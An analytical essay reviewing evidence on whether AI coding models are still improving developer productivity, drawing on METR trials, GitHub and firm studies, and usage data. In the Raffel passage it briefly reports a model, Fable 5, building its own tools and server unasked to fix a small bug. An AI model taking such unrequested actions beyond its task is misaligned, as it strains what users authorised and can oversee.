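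The formula simplifies by assuming that every step is equally likely to fail, that failures are independent and that a single error ruins the job. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, although reasoning models largely avoided this. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, finished 76% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. But the average for all ten fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, less than the formula would suggest. Some agents probably repaired some of their errors.

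O'Bryant's feedback loops let models repair their errors, which changes the calculation. If tests caught nine in ten of a model's errors, and the model retried the step each time, a model that gets 95% of its attempts right would finish 90% of 20-step jobs, and one that gets 99% right would finish 98%. The difference is small, as the staircase analogy implies, whereas without the loop the better model finished more than twice as many jobs. But on a 200-step job the two models would finish 35% and 82% even with the loop, so the better model is again a large improvement for anyone who takes on work ten times as long. O'Bryant's argument therefore applies better to developers who keep giving models jobs of the same size than to Willison, who kept giving them bigger ones.

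How closely a developer supervises also affects how large an improvement they notice. Someone who checks each step before allowing the next turns a 20-step job into twenty one-step jobs, and would notice only the rise from 95% to 99% on each step. This might explain why Willison could go back to Sonnet 4.5 without slowing down, if he was watching both models closely.

### Kling's comparison with the early web

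Arnold Kling uses AI only for things he could have done with it two years earlier. He is an extreme case of a user with few long jobs. His essay is undated, but it was online by 31 July 2026 and one of its readers mentions GPT-5.6 Sol, so he probably wrote it that summer. "Two years ago" would then mean about mid-2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model and before Claude Code.

Kling contrasts his experience of AI with the web of the 1990s, when new tools kept extending what his site could do. He tried all the new tricks from Netscape, then the leading browser company, ran every page from a database, and adopted a Java web server before anyone was sure it would work. Many other people became web developers too. With AI, he sees laboratories building the technology and users experimenting with it, but few people in between who build applications that draw others in. OpenAI's GPTs, customised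 versions of ChatGPT, and Claude's "skills" might have encouraged such builders, but he sees no burst of activity around either. He suspects that builders have no good way to earn money, or that they fear the laboratories will copy whatever succeeds.

Kling compares his experience in 1996, when he had a website to improve, with his experience now, as a user with no pressing project. He partly acknowledges the difference, noting that he was in his forties when the web took off and is now in his seventies, with less stamina and perhaps less imagination. Willison is closer to Kling's position in 1996 and reports new possibilities every few months.

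The web tools that Kling remembers also added visible features, whereas a better model may look the same until someone gives it harder work. AI's closest equivalents to cookies and JavaScript are often changes to the harness. A lawyer who commented on Kling's essay thought GPT-5.6 Sol had improved the quality of drafts, but used the words "game changer" only for a business account that let ChatGPT read files directly from Google Drive. The lawyer finds a game changer about every six months.

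Kling's concern that too few people are building applications on top of the laboratories' models is harder to dismiss. One counterexample is OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that one developer started as an obscure project in November 2025. In his May talk, Willison recalls that by February it was "taking the world by storm" and Mac Minis had begun to sell out around Silicon Valley because people wanted to run it on them. OpenClaw shows that an individual can build a popular application this way, but one success doesn't show how many people are doing so.

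### Cost and capability as reasons to leave the leading models

In October 2026, The Information made a case for diminishing returns based on developers' choice of models, under the headline *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*. The figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. *AI模型遭遇消费降级*, an article by 李佳 (Li Jia) for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, relays that the ten leading high-performance models' share of use on OpenRouter fell from 55% in the first quarter of 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026.

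The explanation in Li's article is mostly about cost. Cheaper models have improved, and users have found that everyday tasks don't require the most expensive ones. Companies in particular send routine work to cheap models and keep the top models for complex reasoning and professional analysis. This makes sense for the two-step user in the table, since on such jobs a cheap model at 95% does nearly as well as an expensive one at 99%.

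Use of the leading models may also have grown even as their share of OpenRouter use dropped to 14%. If total use had grown tenfold over the period, for example, theirs would have grown about two and a half times. Developers who choose a service that makes switching easy may also care more about price than others do. Spending is a more direct measure of demand, and Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic’s Best AI Model Anymore*, reported in August that customers' spending on Anthropic's flagship model was levelling off. Landymore, too, attributes this to cheaper models that do the work well enough.

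Data from Vercel, a web-hosting company that runs a similar service, suggest that many developers want the newest model that is cheap enough for the job. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 56% of the text passing through the service in August. The average price per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge, fell by 23.2%. But *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported that most of Vercel's AI traffic in November ran on models less than two months old. Developers who saw no benefit in new models would have little reason to switch so fast.

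The usage data suggest that many jobs no longer need the best model available, but none of this shows that the leading models have stopped improving. If they had, developers would find them no better than cheaper ones even on hard work, and the companies in Li's account would have no reason to reserve them for that work.

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Raffel (2026) thinks this could eventually make larger models a poor investment. He compares them to airliners, which got faster and bigger for years until the Boeing 747 of the 1960s. Many people expected supersonic travel to follow, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the extra cost and noise, and today's airliners still resemble the 747. Raffel cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training leading models grows about fivefold a year, while the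 computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. He would rather see researchers shrink models that are already good enough.

Raffel's example is an unwanted scrollbar that Willison asked Fable 5 to help with, which Willison described in June in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026). Fable built its own way of taking screenshots and a small server to record what was happening in the browser, then fixed the problem by changing two lines. Willison was struck that it would try almost anything to reach its goal. Raffel thought that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and asked what the extra capability had provided "other than the ability to be lazy".

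Raffel is probably right about this bug. A developer who often fixes page layouts could set up a screenshot tool once and use a cheaper model from then on. But someone has to know which tools a job needs and then build them, and Fable did both without being told how. That saved Willison some effort on a small repair, but a person who could not have built the tools might not have managed the repair without Fable.

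## METR's trials of how much AI speeds up skilled work

Willison, Karpathy and O'Bryant each judged how much AI had changed their own work. METR has tried to measure the change by timing people. It ran one randomised trial in early 2025 and began another that August, then surveyed technical workers in early 2026. In November 2026 it published a pilot of a different kind of trial, which compares people using a newer model with people using an older one.

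### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed jobs the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that job. The developers worked on 246 jobs, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

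On jobs randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

The jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

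Because the developers defined every job before its coin flip, they could not appear more productive just by writing more code or splitting one job into several. With AI they wrote 47% more lines of code per forecasted hour of work, so a researcher who counted lines would have reported a large gain from the same trial. Any study that uses records of developers' output instead of timing their work has to deal with this problem.

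The recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check what came back. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

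- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. They slowed down more on the jobs they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's code was often unreliable.
- The models lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The trial was too small to show how much each of these factors mattered. But several are specific to experts working on mature code, and Becker and colleagues warn that the result is compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for several of the same projects, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such a solution could pass an automatic test of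 its core function and still leave the developer with much of the work. O'Bryant made a similar complaint a year later, that a working version is only about 20% of the job.

### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result. On average, the economists expected savings of 39% and the machine-learning specialists 38%, so both groups were further off than the developers.

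The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long jobs took, so they had a fair idea of which jobs would be long, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work might feel faster, but the evidence for this explanation was mixed.

METR considers the misjudgment a more reliable finding than the slowdown. The slowdown's confidence interval comes within two percentage points of no effect, but even that end is far from the 20% saving the developers believed in. METR also thought that people in other settings were likely to make the same kind of mistake, whereas better models or different ways of working could easily remove the slowdown.

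This is a reason to discount reports of a plateau as well as reports of sudden gains. Developers who don't notice that AI has made them 19% slower might not notice a speedup of the same size from a new model.

### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR came to distrust the trial's data. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. METR now paid $50 an hour, but the method was otherwise much the same.

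METR (2026) estimated that jobs took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new recruits was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI made people faster.

The change between the trials is a little clearer. Tasks took 19% longer with AI in the first trial and 18% less time in the second, so the time needed with AI, relative to the time without it, fell by about 31% (0.82 / 1.19 = 0.69). If the two estimates are treated as independent, their intervals imply a fall of roughly 5% to 50%. AI therefore probably became more helpful to this kind of developer during 2025, even though the second trial could not establish that it was saving them time by the end. But the first estimate covers all 16 developers and the second covers only the ten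 who returned, who may have differed from the other six.

METR's main worry was that some developers and tasks were missing from the second trial. Agents such as Claude Code had spread during 2025, and a growing share of developers said they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to join for this reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI.

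| Problem in the second trial | What it does to the data | Measured gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers refuse to work without AI | People who expect the most from AI are missing | Too low |
| Participants hold back some jobs | Jobs that AI should speed up most are missing | Too low |
| METR pays a third of the earlier rate | More people refuse or hold back jobs | Probably too low |
| Some developers don't finish jobs that they must do without AI | If they give up on slow jobs, work without AI looks faster than it is | Probably too low |
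| Developers do other work while their agents run | They may count waiting time as work, or forget short checks on an agent | Too low or too high |
| Quality differs with and without AI | Extra tests and documentation take time, while careless code saves it | Too low or too high |

Holding back a few jobs can greatly reduce the time saving that a trial measures. One developer admitted to holding back jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has two such jobs, plus eight others that take two hours each with or without AI. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the other eight, they take 16 hours either way and the trial records no saving.

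A bias in the other direction is also possible, because people who have relied on AI for months may be out of practice at working without it. That would make AI look more helpful than it is. Another participant compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds on the true speedup, and that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it called its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The argument for a lower bound assumes that developers can tell which jobs AI will speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt this. The blogger TFD (2026) checked the assumption against METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on jobs where the developer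 had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers could partly predict where AI would help, but the support is weak because TFD had experimented with the cut-off and chosen one that made the difference larger.

TFD then made a rough adjustment for the missing data. If half of the developers and jobs were missing, and the missing half resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, the speedup would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a high figure and doesn't present the result as a best guess. The true figure could still be higher, because the missing jobs may have had larger gains than any that METR recorded. For example, a job that takes two hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time.

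METR expects this selection effect to get worse as AI improves. If so, repeating the trial every year could make progress appear to plateau. With each better model, developers would keep more of the jobs it helps with most out of the trial, so the measured gain on the remaining jobs might hardly rise even if the real gain grew quickly.

### The 2026 survey, and speed against value

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers what they gained from AI. The median answer for speed was 3x, meaning their current tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work, including how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The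 median answers on value were between 1.4x and 2x.

Speed should rise more than value if people now spend time on Cadillac tasks, which they would not have done without AI. For example, suppose an hour of a researcher's core analysis is worth $100. A data dashboard would be worth $110 but take 20 hours to build by hand, so the researcher would never build it. With AI it takes one hour, so building it is worth slightly more than an hour of analysis. The researcher now spends seven hours of the day on analysis, which AI doesn't speed up, and one hour on the dashboard. Without AI, that day's tasks would have taken 27 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report working more than three times as fast. But the value of the day's work has risen from $800 to $810, or about 1%.

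Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reports that people there use AI to generate a good deal of code that they would not bother to write by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. In another case, they redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The value of work can also rise by more than its speed if AI makes it possible to do more important work.

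Kwa also estimates a gain in value from a gain in output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not sped up the other half. Under Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic formula, research output is then the square root of the product of code and other work, so eight times as much code yields about 2.8 (√8) times as much research. But AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers' changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. If a middle figure of 1.83 applied at Anthropic, useful code would have increased about 4.4x and research about 2.1x. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5x, which others at METR dispute.

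The survey is also METR's only source on how gains in value have changed from year to year. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. That is a rise of 54% in the first year and a slower expected rise of 25% in the second. The respondents answered before Fable 5 came out.

The gains reported in METR's survey are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed a gain in value of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could find public examples of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

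The first trial suggests roughly how much to discount the survey. Developers who believed a job took 80 minutes when it took 119 overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents exaggerated as much, their 3x speed gain would really be about 2x, and their 2x value gain about 1.3x. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to other people a year later. If it stayed constant, it would cancel out when calculating proportional growth from one year to the next. But people may remember their old tools as worse than they were, which would make the growth look too large. Willison's account of Opus 4.5 became more dramatic in this way.

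### Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6

When METR gave up on its second trial, its list of alternatives included giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this idea. Participants had to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, or Claude Opus 4.6, which METR was already using in early March. Each person had eight hours of active working time.

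People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the results that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

This design avoids several of the problems that spoiled the second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so the keenest AI users have less reason to stay away, and nobody can hold back a job. Counting only active hours also reduces the confusion over time spent waiting for agents. Most importantly, the pilot compares a newer model directly with an older one. Using the earlier trials to judge whether uplift had grown means comparing an early 2025 group with a late 2025 group that did different jobs for different pay.

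The result is the best evidence so far against the claim that new models have stopped adding to uplift. It also bears on O'Bryant's view that models already made their most important improvement by becoming reliable enough to work in a feedback loop. Opus 4.6 came after Opus 4.5, which Willison found to be right by default, so both models in the pilot were probably past that threshold. The better one still cut the time needed by 45%, although on O'Bryant's view it should have added fairly little.

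But speeding up a script is an ideal job for a feedback loop. An agent can make a change, time the script, keep the change if it helps and try again, all without human judgment. O'Bryant's doubts were about maintainability and documentation, which timing doesn't measure, and a faster script might well be harder to maintain. The pilot therefore leaves open whether Fable 5 helps more than Opus 4.6 with tasks that require judgment.

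A speedup of 1.8x can also correspond to a much smaller improvement in the results, because optimisation often brings large gains at first and small ones later. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in the first 4.4 hours, and to 18 by the end of the eight hours. If people with the newer model reached 18 minutes after 4.4 hours, they would be 1.8 times as fast, but their scripts would be only 10% quicker than the others at that point. A company that runs the script thousands of times might pay a lot for that 10%, while someone who runs it once would have stopped optimising much earlier.

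How much the gain adds to a whole job depends on how much of the job resembles this task. The formula Kwa used for code gives a rough estimate. If half of a researcher's work sped up by 1.8x and the rest stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of √1.8, or 34%. If only a tenth of the work sped up, output would rise by 6%. The survey's respondents had forecast that the value of their work would rise by 25% over the year to March 2027. Fable 5 alone would provide that whole increase for someone if about 38% of their work resembled the pilot task, and much less for someone who mostly reads, plans and talks to colleagues.

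The 1.8x figure is also only a first estimate. METR ran the pilot to try out the method and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main reports. METR assigned people instead of jobs to each condition, which makes the estimate less precise because a few unusually good engineers in one group can shift the average. Because METR counted active human hours, the figure leaves out differences in the two models' running costs and in how long they worked unattended. A model that worked alone for longer could save a person's time without finishing the job any sooner.

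The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But METR can repeat the measurement without asking anyone to give up their tools. To find out whether the growth in uplift between these two models is slowing, METR would need to give the same task to people using a third model.

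## What 100,000 developers wrote, released and had used

METR timed people on separate tasks, so its trials can't measure how much AI increases the output of finished software. Demirer and colleagues studied this in May 2026 using the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, supervised agents, and autonomous agents that work alone until they submit a pull request. Developers wrote more code with each generation, but finished releases increased much less, and total use of new apps did not rise.

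### Matching adopters with developers from a year earlier

These developers chose when to start using AI. People often take up a new tool at the start of a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count work they would have done anyway as an effect of the tool.

Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with someone who had been about as busy. For a developer who started using Claude Code on 10 June 2025, for example, they looked for developers who had opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had never visibly adopted any of the tools. They picked the one with the most similar number of commits, or saved bundles of changes, over the previous 11 weeks. They then measured how far each developer's output rose above its earlier average and subtracted the non-adopter's rise from the adopter's. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial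 burst of experimenting had passed.

They went back a year because a developer who seemed to avoid AI in 2025 might have been using it privately, and those who really did avoid it might have been less active than most. Using the same date in both years balances out holidays and other seasonal patterns. The drawback is that anything else that raised activity during 2025, but not during 2024, would look like an effect of AI.

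Several checks support the method. Adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption. The estimated 36% rise in commits from autocomplete is not far from the 26% productivity gain measured in earlier field experiments. The researchers also applied the method to two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). Adopters of each had a burst of activity that soon faded. In the long run, commits rose by 23% with Docker, compared with 109% with supervised agents. Even if the whole Docker effect came from busy people adopting new tools, most of the agents' effect on commits would remain.

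The same check can be applied to releases, the packaged versions that developers publish with a version number and a list of changes. Releases rose by 20% with supervised agents and by 12% with Docker. The difference is about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points if the two estimates are independent. Subtracting Docker's whole effect is probably too harsh, because Docker may help people release software, but the evidence that agents increase releases is still far weaker than the evidence that they increase commits.

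The percentages also give every developer equal weight, however little they write. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, but this was less than one extra commit a week because they had averaged only 0.4. Commits rose by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21 a week and so gained about 13.

### From lines of code to releases

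| Measure of output | Autocomplete (2022) | Supervised agents (2025) | Autonomous agents (2025) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No separate estimate | +30% |

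In the best-known results from Demirer and colleagues, which are cumulative, commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once supervised agents are included and 180% with all three generations of tools. With all three, projects rise by only 50% and releases by 30%. The researchers added up separate estimates, which for commits were 36%, 109% and 34%. They did not follow one group of developers through all three generations, so the totals are rougher than the separate estimates.

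Some of the shrinkage comes from differences in what each row counts. Wordier code can add lines without making the software more useful, as in METR's first trial. But it can't explain why pull requests rose so much more than releases.

To measure releases, the researchers counted how many of a developer's recent projects had published at least one release each week. A version with ten new features therefore counts the same as a version with one small fix, and the measure would miss any change if developers used AI to put more into each release.

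The 30% figure also leaves out most of the developers in the study, because they had released nothing in the 11 weeks before they adopted AI and a percentage rise from zero is meaningless. The researchers also left out tools such as Lovable and Replit, which are mainly for people who don't program. Someone who used AI to finish a first program would therefore not be counted, even though this is a clear case of AI helping a person do something new to them.

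The researchers looked separately at people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch in February 2025. The effect on their commits fell from its early peak, levelled off during the summer and autumn, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November. There was no similar rise among early users of autocomplete in 2022, who had no new model during the period studied. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice, explain the later gains from supervised agents. This agrees with Willison's view that Opus 4.5 was a turning point, though it concerns the amount of code written, not the amount released.

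### New apps and their early use

Releases on GitHub are still a measure of what developers produce. To find out whether the public was getting and using more software, Demirer and colleagues counted the new products on four marketplaces up to May 2026:

- Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026.
- Google Play had declined from more than 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025. It then recovered to about 60,000.
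- The Chrome Web Store went from about 5,000 new browser extensions a month in 2023 to about 13,000. This growth began in 2024, before most developers had agents.
- SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

The researchers then added up how much people used each month's new apps during their first three months. They counted downloads where they could, and ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish download figures. Total early use did not rise on any of the four marketplaces. For Apple and Google it was about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and for Chrome it kept falling.

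A larger share of new apps and extensions also attracted few users. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues argue that these figures rule out the main ways in which the extra apps could have benefited consumers. Flat total use does count against a wave of new hits, and against a mass of small apps that together attract many new users. But people could also have switched to apps that suited them better, which would leave total use unchanged. The researchers reject this because a growing share of apps has almost no users. They overlook the growing number of apps, which means that more apps can find a modest audience even if a smaller share of them does. For example, if 21% of 40,000 new apps reach ten ratings, that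 is 8,400 apps. If the share falls to 14% but the number of new apps rises to 80,000, it is 11,200.

The figures also can't show why use stayed flat. The extra apps may be poor, perhaps because AI lets people publish ideas that weren't worth the effort before. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but compete for the same limited attention in search results and recommendations. Good apps may also take more than three months to spread. And some useful software never reaches a store, such as the apps one of the economists behind *Formal Uplift* builds for personal use.

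The evidence is mixed on the test for final output set out at the start. People are releasing more software than the earlier trend would suggest, but there is no sign that other people are using more of it.

### Why much better models can look like a plateau

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to a bottleneck. At each stage, someone has to do further work on what the previous stage produced, such as reviewing the code, fitting it into the project or deciding whether a version is ready. If AI produces far more code but the people at the later stages can't do more than before, most of the extra code adds little.

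How much output grows when only one input increases depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. Above one, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimated an elasticity of 0.25 from the autocomplete results, which is close to the shoe example.

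A simplified version with two inputs shows what this implies. Let X be the amount of work that AI produces, H the amount of human effort at the later stages and Y the finished work. Economists' standard formula raises each input to the power (0.25 − 1)/0.25, which is −3. If the two inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here for illustration, the formula is:

Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

At the start, X and H are both 1, so Y is 1. Doubling X cuts X⁻³ to 1/8 and the sum in brackets to 0.5625, which raises Y by 21%, to 1.21. Doubling H as well would double Y. If X rises tenfold while H stays at 1, X⁻³ falls to 0.001, the sum to 0.5005, and Y rises to about 1.26. However large X becomes, the sum can't fall below 0.5, so Y can't rise by more than 26% unless H also increases.

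| AI output (X) | Human stages (H) | Finished work (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.52 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.6 |

Suppose each of the first four rows describes a company with a newer model than the row before. The first upgrade raises finished work by a useful 21%. The second multiplies AI output by five but raises finished work by only 4%. The third multiplies AI output by ten, and finished work barely changes. A manager who looked only at finished work would conclude that AI had reached a plateau. The next model can reliably do half of the reviewing and testing, so each hour of human effort at these stages covers twice as much work. Finished work doubles, even though the new model writes no more code than the previous one.

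The researchers' own estimates put the weight on the earlier stage's output at 0.75 instead of 0.5, with five steps between a line of code and a release. Applying the formula five times with these values gives a maximum rise in releases of about 9%, however much code autocomplete helps people write. On this calculation, the 228% rise in lines of code in 2022 had already brought nearly all the extra releases that faster typing could bring.

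Yet releases rose by 20% with supervised agents, about twice that limit. The obvious explanation is that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing a pull request. Demirer and colleagues found that the formula that fitted autocomplete predicted only about a third of the rise in files, commits and pull requests with supervised agents, which also suggests this. The comparison for releases is less reliable, given how much releases rose with Docker.

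The estimate of 0.25 is rough because it comes from six averages for a single tool and assumes that every stage works in the same way. The researchers call the formula highly stylised and the results suggestive.

The 26% limit also assumes that H stays fixed, but H can change. For example, a programmer might spend half the day writing code and half reviewing it. If AI takes over all the writing, the programmer can review all day. H then doubles, and the limit on finished work rises from 26% to 152%. Progress in models would therefore look most like a plateau where the people at the later stages are already fully occupied, or where a company doesn't move people to those stages.

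### More code than output at 718 firms

GitHub's public projects leave out most of the software that companies write for their customers or themselves. In November 2025, only about 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent could be identified from public projects. Studies inside companies cover some of this missing work.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms up to March 2026, including code, calendars and task lists. The records came from a company that helps managers track engineering work. Firms take different amounts of time to approve new software, so they compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not yet adopted it or never did.

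After a firm adopted agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured the firm's output by the tasks and larger projects it completed, counting a task only once its code was in use. Both measures rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish the change from zero, and the data rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. To check whether tasks had become larger, the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each would take an engineer, and found no change in the average.

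The illustrative formula gives a similar answer. If AI increases X by between 23% and 30% and H stays the same, finished work rises by between 9% and 11%. This isn't strong evidence for an elasticity as low as 0.25, because with such a small rise in X, a formula with much freer substitution would give a similar result, about 11% to 14%. The data also don't rule out that output did not rise at all.

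The evidence from code review is more direct. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. AI therefore created more work for reviewers, both by increasing the number of changes and by producing changes that needed more attention.

### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

In early 2026 Microsoft gave its engineers access to two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimated that engineers who started using them in the first full week of January merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. A merged pull request is one that the project has accepted. They used the records of engineers who used neither tool to predict how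 many pull requests adopters would have merged without the agents. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and, as expected, found no effect.

These engineers already had AI autocomplete, chat and an agent in their code editors, so the 24% is a gain on top of earlier AI tools. That counts against the claim that uplift has stopped growing. The gain also lasted for the four months of the study. The estimate was 29% for February and 20% for March and April, but their intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

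In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found that commits to open-source projects rose by 36% when agents were a project's first visible AI tool, but by only 3% when the project had already used an AI code editor. They take this as a sign of diminishing returns, but only 117 projects had used an AI editor first, and the interval around the 3% estimate runs from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%. The data end in November 2025, so they miss almost all of the period after Opus 4.5 came out. Adding a second AI tool may have helped little in 2025 and more in 2026 because the later agents were better.

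Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. They acknowledge that merging a pull request is not the same as delivering value. Their surveys suggest that some of the extra work was new. One engineer used an agent to split a huge test project into five files, which they would never have taken on before. That may make later work easier, but customers would not notice it.

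### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

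It reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

AI's share of this increase is less certain. By comparing developers who used AI with coworkers who did not in the same month, He and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time in early 2026. AI could have caused that too, for example by reviewing everyone's code, but so could some other change at the company. The effect of AI was therefore between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

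The researchers found little sign that developers were gaming the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. But these figures don't show how valuable the extra features were, and some of the fixes may have been for bugs that AI had introduced.

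The gain was also expensive. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about twenty times as much, while pull requests per developer rose by about 1.7 times. The gain also varied with the age of the project. Adopting AI was followed by 44% more pull requests in projects begun since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. METR's first trial also found little benefit for experts working on mature projects.

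He and colleagues looked for a further gain after each of three model releases, including Opus 4.5, and found no clear one. This seems to conflict with the sharp rise among early Claude Code users on GitHub, but the study is weak evidence either way. It compares people who used AI with people who did not, and after the last release only 36 developers were still working without it. This method also can't detect a benefit that reached the whole company at once. Opus 4.5 may well have mattered, since the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose most steeply after its release.

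### Handing code review to AI

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mostly by using AI for review as well. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also looked less closely, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

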